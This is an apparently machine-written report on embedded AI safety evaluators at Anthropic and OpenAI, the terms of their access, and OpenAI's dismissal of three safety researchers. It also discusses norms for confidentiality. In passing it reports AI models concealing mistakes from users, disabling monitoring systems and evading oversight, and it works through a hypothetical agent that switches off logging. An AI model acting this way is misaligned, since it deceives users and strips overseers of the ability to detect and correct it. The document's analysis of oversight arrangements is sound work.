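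Amodei wanted evaluators inside AI companies mainly because outsiders can't otherwise verify a company's promise to slow down. Tests of a finished model show how it behaves, but not whether staff skipped a safety check to meet a deadline. Embedded evaluators could look into this "at the level of nuts and bolts", he wrote in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

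Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on social media the same day, 12 September. He called independent evaluators with "employee-like access" a great idea and added that "we will do the same", according to Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace*.

Altman's short post did not say what the phrase covered, and this omission later caused most of the trouble. Employees of a large company rarely see everything. An engineer who can read the source code may not have access to customers' conversations or the lawyers' files. But most employees can read internal messages, ask colleagues questions without permission, and come across things they weren't looking for.

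Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later, according to Reuters. At the end of September both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that lists independent evaluation among its four safety measures. The accord did not specify how to carry out the evaluations, so a company could comply with it while doing much less than Altman had promised.

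### The fear that evaluators will help rivals

The private negotiations were more difficult than the public statements suggested. Two people familiar with them told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that the account did not apply to all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications.

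The two people said that the companies feared embedded evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. An evaluator could do this without stealing anything, because someone who has watched a training method fail at one company can't forget it when advising a competitor.

Developers already accept this risk from their own staff, who move between companies. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September with a public warning about extinction, had worked at OpenAI. Unlike an employee's work, which makes the company money, an evaluator's report may embarrass the company just as it tries to sell shares to the public. Reuters described the fear but gave no example of an evaluator passing on secrets.

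Under two precautions discussed in the talks, company employees would observe embedded teams as they worked, and an evaluator embedded at one company could not work at another at the same time. Observation would make interviews less candid, since few engineers will admit that a safeguard doesn't work while a colleague is watching. METR evidently saw this problem, because it proposed on 14 October that developers allow private interviews with staff, as Reuters reported.

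The second precaution would be a problem if companies applied it to whole organisations, because few groups can do this work. They evidently have not, since METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. A ban on individuals is more practical, especially for a group that already separates its teams as strictly as METR does, but it would still prevent any one person from comparing two companies' safeguards from the inside.

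Neither precaution helps when evaluators need the secret itself. A third person, with knowledge of past dealings with the developers, told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information evaluators need to judge a model's risk. For example, details of how a developer rewards a model during training are commercially valuable, but they are also some of the best evidence of whether training encouraged the model to deceive people.

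### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic also encourages staff to do so, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch.

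There are three exceptions: customer data, legally privileged information, and details of model architecture (the internal design of the neural network). Anthropic withholds some safety information from the public because it could be misused or is commercially sensitive, the same reasons it redacts its risk reports. Its solution is to let evaluators see far more than the public can and have them publish reasoned conclusions.

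That explains why the public can't see the architecture, but it explains less well why METR can't, since METR will see plenty of other commercially sensitive material. Anthropic probably reasons that a rival could put a good architecture to use quickly, while an evaluator can study most of a model's behaviour without knowing its architecture. The other two exceptions are easier to understand. Customers have their own claim to privacy, and a company that shows its lawyers' advice to outsiders may lose the right to keep that advice out of court.

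The exceptions could still keep evaluators from information they need. If Anthropic adopted a design that let a model do more of its reasoning in a form people can't read, evaluators who relied on the model's written reasoning would need to know. Companies often have lawyers direct the investigation of a serious incident, which can make the resulting documents privileged. A broad reading of the exception for privileged material would keep METR from some of the records it needs to report on incidents, one of the main jobs Amodei gave to evaluators.

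Anthropic cannot veto METR's assessments of its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories that it defined in advance. METR can publicly describe those redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Five months earlier, Anthropic had a general veto over METR's review of the company's section on automated research.

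The material Anthropic may redact seems to overlap with the material METR cannot access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives customer data, privileged information and "certain model architecture details" as examples of possible redactions. If METR never sees such material, Anthropic will rarely need to remove it from a report. A large redaction in a published assessment would therefore be surprising, and METR would be free to say so.

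#### Independence and numbers

Anthropic set four conditions for evaluators of frontier models. They need enough expertise to notice when a test has failed, for instance because the model was pretending to be aligned. They need financial and operational independence from the developer. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* gives the example of a rule against owning the developer's shares or taking its funding. Evaluators also need access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish without prior restriction.

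Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access don't meet that last condition, because they need the company's approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving one of them, SecureBio, more access and wider publication rights after its current review. METR was the only evaluator at the highest level in October. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, before settling what Faculty could see or how it would report.

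Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison overstates METR's independence, because METR is at Anthropic by invitation, while a bank examiner works for a regulator and the bank cannot end the examination.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected to the comparison for another reason. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he said that large banks get whole teams of rotating examiners, and that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with risk reviews, training records and incident reports, while also designing their own tests. METR had to hand much of the reading in the Hugging Face investigation to AI assistants, which supports his worry, since wide access is less useful to a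 team that can't read what it receives.

The first of METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report came out five days after the announcement, so METR had probably done most of that work under its earlier terms.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether models deceive the people who build and test them. Transluce examines the tests that developers use, and Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. In a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needed. These could include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff.

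The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter thezvi quotes the announcements at length, regarded all four as credible choices. Their terms differ considerably.

| Assessor | Scope | Duration | Access to staff | Publication | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four claims about whether models subvert their developers and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, with six people | Employees OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others | Two reports, with a special rule for what employees say in conversation | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |
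| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a broader study of monitoring still under negotiation | None reported | None reported | Findings, after redaction | Confidential information |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of the alignment tests OpenAI runs late in training | Six weeks; about eight more intended in early 2027 | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Findings, except results about models used only inside OpenAI | Confidential information |
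| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs, and alignment | None reported | Works with OpenAI's researchers; no further terms reported | Findings as the work progresses | Confidential information |

The entries on redaction for METR, Transluce and Goodfire are based on OpenAI's general statement that assessors may publish after OpenAI removes confidential information. Individual contracts may include more detail.

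Apollo's task has the clearest boundaries. OpenAI wants to be able to say that training did not reward models for subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will report on the training claim first and then on the other three. There is already some reason to doubt these claims. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which also relays TechCrunch, says OpenAI has published findings that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, left instructions telling future versions of itself to hide mistakes and misbehaviour from users.

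For this work, Apollo will receive relevant training code and data, along with records of training runs that include the model's reasoning and the rewards it received, and will be able to query intermediate checkpoints. Few outsiders have seen such material. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley of Palisade Research, another safety group, said this access matters because, when a model does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down, only the training data can show whether its developer trained it to pass.

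OpenAI may still withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. OpenAI agreed not to withhold anything merely because it might look bad. That promise will be difficult to enforce, since damaging information about how a company trains its models will nearly always also be valuable intellectual property. Apollo said that a truly independent evaluation would need the same access as an employee has, including to useful records that a developer might prefer to hide. It called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

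METR's assessment concerns one very large run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. METR can sample checkpoints from the run, read the recorded attempts and see what OpenAI's monitors flagged. It sets its own priorities within those limits. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed in October. METR had also wanted to examine internal incidents.

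Transluce's ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves the same gap as OpenAI's older contracts, under which findings about a model can stay secret permanently if OpenAI never releases it.

Goodfire's arrangement looks least like an independent assessment. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement resembled contract work. He also relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused. The refusal may show that Goodfire values its independence, but readers of its findings should still know that OpenAI was once a possible buyer.

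### Apollo's attestation rule

Apollo cannot publish information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an approved engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a coding agent switched off a logging tool last month, and that the engineer's team recorded this as a software fault. If the agent did it to avoid monitoring, the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use is false.

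At this point Apollo can't publish the story. The rule as Apollo describes it restricts publication, so the researcher can presumably still use the conversation to decide where to look. Apollo could search the records it has for the agent's commands and written reasoning from the time of the incident. If it found them, it would have independent evidence of the incident and could report it even if OpenAI disputed the engineer's account. OpenAI could ask Apollo to redact confidential details, such as the agent's exact words, and Apollo could tell readers how much the redaction weakened the evidence.

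If Apollo found nothing, it could ask OpenAI for an attestation, in effect an official statement that the incident happened. If OpenAI confirmed the incident, Apollo could publish that, again subject to redaction. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could write that it could not verify the claim about internal use because OpenAI had refused to attest to relevant information, but it could not mention the logging tool.

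There is a good case for a rule like this. The engineer may have misremembered the story or heard it secondhand, and a published rumour about a rogue agent would be hard to correct. It is also easier to hold a company to a formal statement than to an employee's remark over coffee. The right to report a refusal gives OpenAI a reason to confirm true claims, because a list of refusals would look bad.

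A reader could not learn much from a single refusal, though. OpenAI might refuse because the story was false, because it was true and embarrassing, or because it would reveal how the monitoring system works. Apollo's report would look much the same in all three cases.

The limits on scope also make the rule stricter. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods. If the agent was running on a model outside the agreed list, or switched off the logging tool a week before the agreed period began, Apollo may have no records to search. Apollo could then publish only if OpenAI was willing to confirm the story.

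Asking for an attestation could also expose the engineer. OpenAI would learn from the request that somebody has discussed the logging tool, which perhaps only three of the approved employees know about. A careful assessor would look for documentary evidence first and ask for confirmation only if the search failed. Employees who are not on the approved list face this problem sooner. If one of them contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report. An employee who thinks a manager is covering something up would have to let the company know about the conversation before it took place.

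### The dispute over employee-like access

Most critics of OpenAI's agreements objected that the agreements fell well short of Altman's pledge. They did not object to the projects themselves, which Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, considered reasonable collaborations.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx asked people to imagine being an employee who had no access to Slack and could discuss company information only with approved coworkers.

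Internal messages would be unusually useful to an evaluator because people write them without an evaluator in mind. They might show that staff argued about a safety test for a week before management overruled them, which the final report on the test would probably leave out. They also contain gossip, personal matters and the commercial plans that developers most fear losing to a rival, so OpenAI has some reason to hesitate. It could have allowed access to only the channels of the teams under assessment.

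Mother Jones also reported that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team and the employees the team may interview. A developer might reasonably want to check outsiders' backgrounds before sharing an unreleased model with them. But it could also use the same power to keep out its most persistent critics, and outsiders would have trouble telling why someone was rejected.

Two of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn were among the sharpest critics. Both have a grievance, but they also saw some of these arrangements from the inside. Tomek Korbak, who had been the company's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements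 in access, and asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already made a public commitment.

Responding to several of these points, OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and seek official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for timely safety claims.

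The absence of standards is a weaker excuse than it would have been in September, because Anthropic announced its agreement with METR a month before OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI could have copied the terms. Ahmad's defence is better, because a small team with complete records of one training run may reach a firmer conclusion about that run than a team that has access to a whole company but can read only a fraction of what it finds. Apollo's and METR's projects could well produce the most detailed public evidence so far about how misbehaviour develops during training.

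They would still not fill the role Amodei described. Mowshowitz pointed out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considered the main purpose of embedded evaluators. Apollo's study of internal use might uncover some incidents, but only attempts at subversion by the models it covers. California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. An evaluator with a general power to examine incidents could have told the public a good deal about that figure, whether or not a court accepts it.

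Short assessments are a further difficulty, because a developer that knows when a six-week assessment will end can postpone a controversial decision until the assessors have gone. Amodei's pledge called for ongoing access, which lets an evaluator notice when a company relaxes a safeguard halfway through a project. OpenAI says it plans longer engagements and presented these agreements as a first phase.

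OpenAI's announcement linked the assessments to its commitments under the White House Accord. It did not mention Altman's pledge, which Mowshowitz took as a sign that the company was retreating to the easier commitment. He hoped he was wrong and that the pilots would lead to something broader. The first evidence of whether they do will come from the wider monitoring study that METR is still negotiating and from Transluce's second assessment in early 2027. METR had listed no findings from the new OpenAI agreement by 23 November, a week after the announcement.

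## Private exchanges between company staff and outside researchers

Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with any OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list. Most contact between company staff and independent researchers follows no such procedure, partly because people move between the two groups and keep their friends. Mikita Balesni helped found Apollo before he joined OpenAI, and his colleague Jasmine Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed both of them and another safety researcher, Tomek Korbak, in a dispute about how employees may share information with outsiders.

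### How information passes informally

An employee might send an outside researcher a draft for comment, ask in a message whether a test result looks strange, or seek advice over dinner about a disagreement with a manager. Outsiders send drafts to employees too. In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote a proposal asking companies to avoid models that reason for longer while writing down fewer of the steps. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Hindustan Times, Balesni posted a link to the proposal in an OpenAI Slack channel. The channel included two dozen staff, among them the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it,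 and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

Companies probably could not agree on such a commitment without exchanges like this. Each would be giving up a possible advantage on the condition that the others did too, so someone has to find out what the others would accept.

A draft can still reveal something after its author has removed the secrets. If an employee suddenly asks for advice about models whose reasoning people can't read, a well-informed reader may guess that the company is building one. The guess is weak when people at several companies are already discussing the subject, and much stronger when nobody else is.

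### Asking before confiding

People often agree quickly when asked to keep something confidential. *Can you keep this confidential?*, a July 2020 LessWrong post by Raymond Arnold (Raemon), argues that most people are bad at both making and answering this request, and that they assume anyone can keep a secret with little effort. Arnold admitted that he used to say what he was thinking before remembering it was private, and had spent several years learning not to.

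Arnold had learned to notice when a conversation was approaching a secret, and then to slow down or change the subject. Someone else had suggested keeping two mental pictures of an organisation, one with only public information and one with everything, and speaking from one of them at a time. This worked for at least two people Arnold knew, but had not yet worked for him. He also thought that a listener should know who talks to whom, since telling one person may amount to telling another, and should consider whether they can bear a worrying secret alone.

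Arnold's post includes a sample promise that the listener makes before hearing anything. If the secret turned out to concern a third party, the listener would try to ask the speaker before passing it on, but might have to decide alone if time were short. The speaker can say in advance how they would want such a case handled, and then choose whether to share the secret.

Stating the limits of confidentiality in advance suits AI safety well. Suppose an employee wants to tell a friend about a model that has evaded the company's monitoring, and he first warns her that he would go to the authorities if he thought lives were at risk. She may then tell him less or find a different listener, but she won't discover his conditions after she has told him.

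A member of Arnold's audience asked how anyone can show that they are trustworthy, given that a secret's existence is much of what has to be kept secret. A discreet person can't list the secrets they have kept. People mostly judge one another by known leaks, but someone with no known leaks may never have been told a secret.

#### Who else may know, and for how long

A promise of confidentiality often leaves it unclear whether the listener may tell a spouse, a lawyer or a colleague. Conjecture avoids this ambiguity for its secret projects by naming everyone who may discuss them. Two researchers can similarly agree in a sentence or two who else may be told. Such an agreement matters most when the listener belongs to an organisation, because an employee who confides in one member of a research group may not realise that the group normally shares such things internally.

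The promise also needs an end point. Arnold asked whether a listener has to keep a secret until death, a question people seldom settle when they share one. Asking someone to keep a secret until the model is released is more realistic than asking them to keep it forever, and such a promise is much easier to keep.

Some people prefer not to accept secrets. In a later forum dispute, one user warned others to be careful about what they told a prominent member who saw serious disadvantages in accepting confidential information. People who refuse secrets hear less, but they can publish what they work out for themselves without being suspected of breaking a promise. Refusing is reasonable as long as the speaker knows about it before sharing anything.

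#### Hiding without misleading

*The onion test for integrity*, a forum post, proposes that people and institutions may hide information but should not mislead others about what they are hiding. In its example, a person says they generally keep their health private, so nobody takes their silence to mean they are well.

An independent researcher could say that AI company employees sometimes tell them about unreleased models, and that they never repeat what they hear. Readers would then know that the researcher's public comments may leave things out. Under this norm, the researcher could decline to forecast a model's abilities, but could not publish a forecast they privately knew to be wrong. The disclosure carries some risk for a researcher with only one friend at an AI company, since it would point to that friend as the source.

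#### Removing secrets and declaring interests

Balesni says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents, which are reasonable precautions. But an employee and an employer can disagree about which details are sensitive, and general permission to talk to someone doesn't mean that a particular paragraph is safe to share. It would be safer for the employee to get written approval of the exact draft, and for the outsider to ask whether the employee has it.

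Outside researchers may also have several interests at once. That summer Greenblatt worked for Redwood, was a contractor on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and was trying to persuade companies not to build a certain kind of model. METR has since hired him. None of this is improper, and people wanted his help because of his expertise. But an employee answering his questions might reasonably want to know whether they were for the investigation or for his proposal to the companies.

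Anyone who receives confidential information should say what else they could use it for. Obvious things to declare include money, job offers and any public campaign that the information would help. Employees have interests too. They may own shares in the company or want outside support for their side of an internal argument.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Before joining OpenAI, Korbak, Wang and Balesni started a paper on monitoring the reasoning that models write down, which they wrote with people from several companies. At OpenAI, Korbak studied why this reasoning had become harder to monitor in models like Astra, the company's newest. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe. Balesni worked on tests of alignment and on the proposed commitment between companies.

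Some of the staff's contact with outside researchers was part of their jobs. When OpenAI let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, it put Korbak on the team that worked with METR. METR had brought in Greenblatt to help read the records, and Korbak says he communicated with him through OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. People inside OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep METR from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access.

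On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he said he was concerned about a race to build models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks, OpenAI told staff that it was investigating the leak.

Security staff questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Hindustan Times, the company suspected them of telling an outside researcher about the internal design of its models. Balesni says investigators told him they suspected Greenblatt of the leak and wanted to read the researchers' Signal conversations with him. Some of the researchers had set those chats to delete messages automatically. About a week later, on 1 October, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed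 them.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports being given | Researcher's response | What OpenAI has said about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR; using unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still developing | It had not approved Signal, but this was not the only reason |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | OpenAI supported the work, and he never shared its intellectual property | The same statement about Signal |
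| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and opened one sensitive email by accident | It had no problem with the access itself |

#### OpenAI's account

OpenAI says it dismissed the researchers for violating clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that their safety concerns played no part. Associated Press (2026) quotes the company as saying it can't do its work "without a high degree of trust". OpenAI told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* adds that the company found a "pattern of misconduct".

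OpenAI has not publicly said what the misconduct was. When TechCrunch asked which policies the researchers had broken, the company did not answer directly, according to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*. An employer can have good reasons to withhold such details, since they may be confidential and publishing accusations against former staff could be unfair and legally risky. Zvi Mowshowitz, who is generally critical of OpenAI's handling of the case, accepts that the company might have legitimate reasons that it can't easily share.

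OpenAI also had real security problems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that staff had complained since before ChatGPT's release in 2022 that outsiders, including foreign governments, could access the company's technology fairly easily. Anyone with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects. In August 2026 a senior executive reassigned a quarter of the production engineers to security, according to one source. In October federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The charge has no known connection to the three researchers, but a company in this position might well start enforcing rules it had neglected.

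#### The researchers' account

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source of The Information's article or knowing who was. They pointed out that the article had damaged their effort to get companies to limit such designs. They also said they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

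In the letter, the researchers wrote that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was developing its policies as it went along, and that Korbak had tried to follow them "as they then stood". Wang says she told the executive within minutes that she had opened the email, and didn't tell anyone what it contained. The researchers also mentioned a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they said OpenAI had never raised with them.

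They say none of them received a written explanation. Korbak believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning about losing the ability to monitor AI agents, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext. After the Wall Street Journal published its investigation, he said part of him hoped the firings had only resulted from a badly run inquiry by tired and suspicious people.

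#### What is established and what is disputed

OpenAI had authorised Korbak to work with METR, which neither side disputes. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal for this purpose, and Korbak acknowledges using it. The dispute is over whether any of the three passed on information they had no right to share, whether the policies were clear at the time, and why OpenAI chose dismissal.

The company's suspicions also involve several different acts. A person could use an unapproved app without sharing a secret on it, or share a secret with Greenblatt without wanting a journalist to hear it. OpenAI's published statements don't accuse the three of being The Information's source. Early reports described the information at issue inconsistently. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure,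 which may or may not mean the design of its models.

Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to The Information, and told the Journal that he never gives confidential material to reporters. His denials address the suspicion that he was the reporters' source, but not what employees had told him. He was entitled to some confidential material as an investigator, however, and all three researchers separately deny sharing secrets improperly.

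The disappearing messages make the matter harder to resolve, because neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them to show whether anyone revealed a secret. Korbak describes the setting as basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and it does protect a conversation if someone steals a phone, but an employer investigating a leak will naturally find it suspicious. An approved channel that kept records would have been better for both sides.

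Wang's case is the most puzzling. She says OpenAI cited her email access as the reason, but OpenAI says it had no problem with it. Both statements could be true if the company objected to something connected with the access, but it hasn't publicly identified any such objection.

Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, notes in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed the White House accord on outside evaluation. The three, who have experience helping AI whistleblowers, accuse the company of promising to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissing people for doing so. The timing looks bad, but a company can welcome evaluators and limit what its staff send them without contradicting itself. The accusation is strongest against the reason Korbak says he was given for his dismissal,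 because OpenAI had told him to talk to METR and apparently gave him no example of what he did wrong.

Congressman Greg Casar said that the company seemed to be firing whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, knew of no law that protects disclosures to private safety organisations and doubted that the law should protect them. He took no position on whether the firings were right.

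### The Aschenbrenner precedent

OpenAI had already dismissed two safety researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on controlling future AI systems far more capable than people, and Pavel Izmailov had spent time on the same team. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported at the time that nobody outside the company knew what information was involved.

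Aschenbrenner later said that he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He claimed that OpenAI used this as a pretext and actually fired him for taking concerns about its security to the board. The security complaints that former staff described in 2026 make it more believable that his concerns had some basis, but they don't show why he was fired.

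Both cases involve a safety researcher who shared written work with outsiders and disagreed with the company about whether it was sensitive. But Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly what he had done, so people could argue about whether sharing one document deserved dismissal. Mowshowitz thinks this made the company look worse, and suggests the experience may have influenced how OpenAI handled the later case. When a company gives no details, its account is harder to refute, but its remaining staff can't learn what to avoid.

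The outsiders' roles also differed. In 2026 Greenblatt was working on an investigation that OpenAI had agreed to, and Balesni says he had permission to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt. Employees who thought in 2024 that authorisation would protect them now have reason to ask exactly what it covers.

### When former employees stay silent

Outsiders judging disputes like these often look to former employees. A former employee's silence is hard to interpret if they have signed a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Unlike an NDA, which protects particular information, such an agreement can forbid criticism based entirely on public facts. Under the OpenAI exit agreement that Piper described, a former employee who said nothing might have been satisfied with the company's safety work, uninterested in public argument, or afraid of losing equity.

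Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, gave up equity to keep his right to criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. People could take his criticism seriously partly because he had given up so much to make it. They could not infer that colleagues who kept quiet had no serious concerns, since few people can afford to give up their equity.

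In 2024 some people on the forums tried to work out which former employees had signed the agreement. It forbade signers to acknowledge it, but those not bound by it could say so. If enough of them did, the continued silence of the others would begin to suggest that they were bound.

How much a former employee's silence reveals depends on how many of those who are free to speak say so. Suppose 100 people have left a company, and 60 of them signed an agreement restricting what they can say. If 20 of the other 40 announce that they are free to speak, 75% of the remaining 80 people have signed. If 36 announce it, 94% of the remaining 64 have signed. When few people respond, silence therefore reveals little about any individual, and it would be unfair to treat everyone who ignored the question as gagged, since some would not have seen it.

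According to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, Sam Altman wrote that summer that OpenAI had removed the clauses that required silence and let it revoke stock options in May. This made later silence somewhat easier to interpret, though former employees may still keep quiet to protect friendships or future jobs, and confidentiality agreements can prevent them from sharing the evidence for opinions they are free to express. Korbak, Balesni and Wang all criticised OpenAI within about a week of leaving, which suggests that no non-disparagement agreement restrained them.

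### Evidence of a chilling effect

The three researchers warned that their dismissals would make colleagues afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders. Korbak later told the Journal that people at OpenAI were telling him they were already afraid to do so. Wang worried that employees would be too frightened to tell auditors what was really happening. Two other former employees, Pamela Mishkin and Girish Sastry, also criticised the company publicly. Mishkin called the dismissals a clear attempt to weaken its commitments to outside evaluators.

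This evidence is thin. Korbak has a grievance, and the colleagues he mentioned are anonymous. Mishkin and Sastry had left OpenAI, so they could not report from inside it. Mowshowitz observed that current staff had made no public comment. Fear could explain their silence, but they might also have been told by the company not to discuss personnel matters, or have known no more than anyone else.

The effect is still plausible. OpenAI dismissed three prominent employees on the same day without publicly explaining which of their actions had broken a rule. Employees who don't know where the limit is will probably stay well away from it, even if the company was right about all three. Korbak and colleagues made essentially this argument when they wrote that everyone at OpenAI was now guessing.

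OpenAI staff had been fairly outspoken before. According to the researchers' letter, 394 employees signed the petition for slower AI development that summer. While working at the company, Balesni had posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. A marked fall in such public statements would be some evidence of fear, but private messages to outside researchers matter more, and nobody outside the company can count them. Official disclosures are a poor substitute measure because OpenAI could keep publishing them even if its staff stopped discussing their worries with outsiders. It has since disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems.

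More specifically, the researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to abandon METR. OpenAI did not abandon METR, which was among the four organisations it signed agreements with in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi writes that all three researchers objected that the restrictions in those agreements made it easy for the company to hide things. He thought limiting contact with staff so soon after the dismissals could discourage them further.

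### Written rules for contact with outsiders

In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. In an internal memo, a research leader said the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it meant it, and he regarded clear and good rules as an early test.

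OpenAI does not appear to have published a general policy on private exchanges between staff and outside researchers by late November 2026, though it may have given staff one privately. It did describe procedures for embedded assessments, including Apollo's rules on contact with staff. These cover how an approved employee should deal with Apollo, but not whether an engineer may ask a friend at Redwood to comment on a draft.

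A useful policy would specify who can authorise a conversation, and whether that permission covers a subject, a document or everything a project requires. It would list the approved messaging apps and specify how long to keep messages. It should also set out what happens to an employee who promptly reports an honest mistake, because the threat of dismissal gives people a reason to hide mistakes.

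Clear rules can still be bad for safety. OpenAI could end the uncertainty by forbidding unsupervised contact with outside researchers, but that would also end most of the exchanges the three were defending. Anthropic's instructions for METR are a better model because they combine a general permission with a short list of exceptions. An Anthropic employee who wanted to discuss the kind of design behind the OpenAI leak inquiry would know beforehand that model architecture is one of the exceptions.

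## Testing public models without an agreement

A researcher who tests a released model from an ordinary account has not signed an NDA, but the terms of service forbid much of the testing that would show whether the model's safeguards work.

### What the terms forbid

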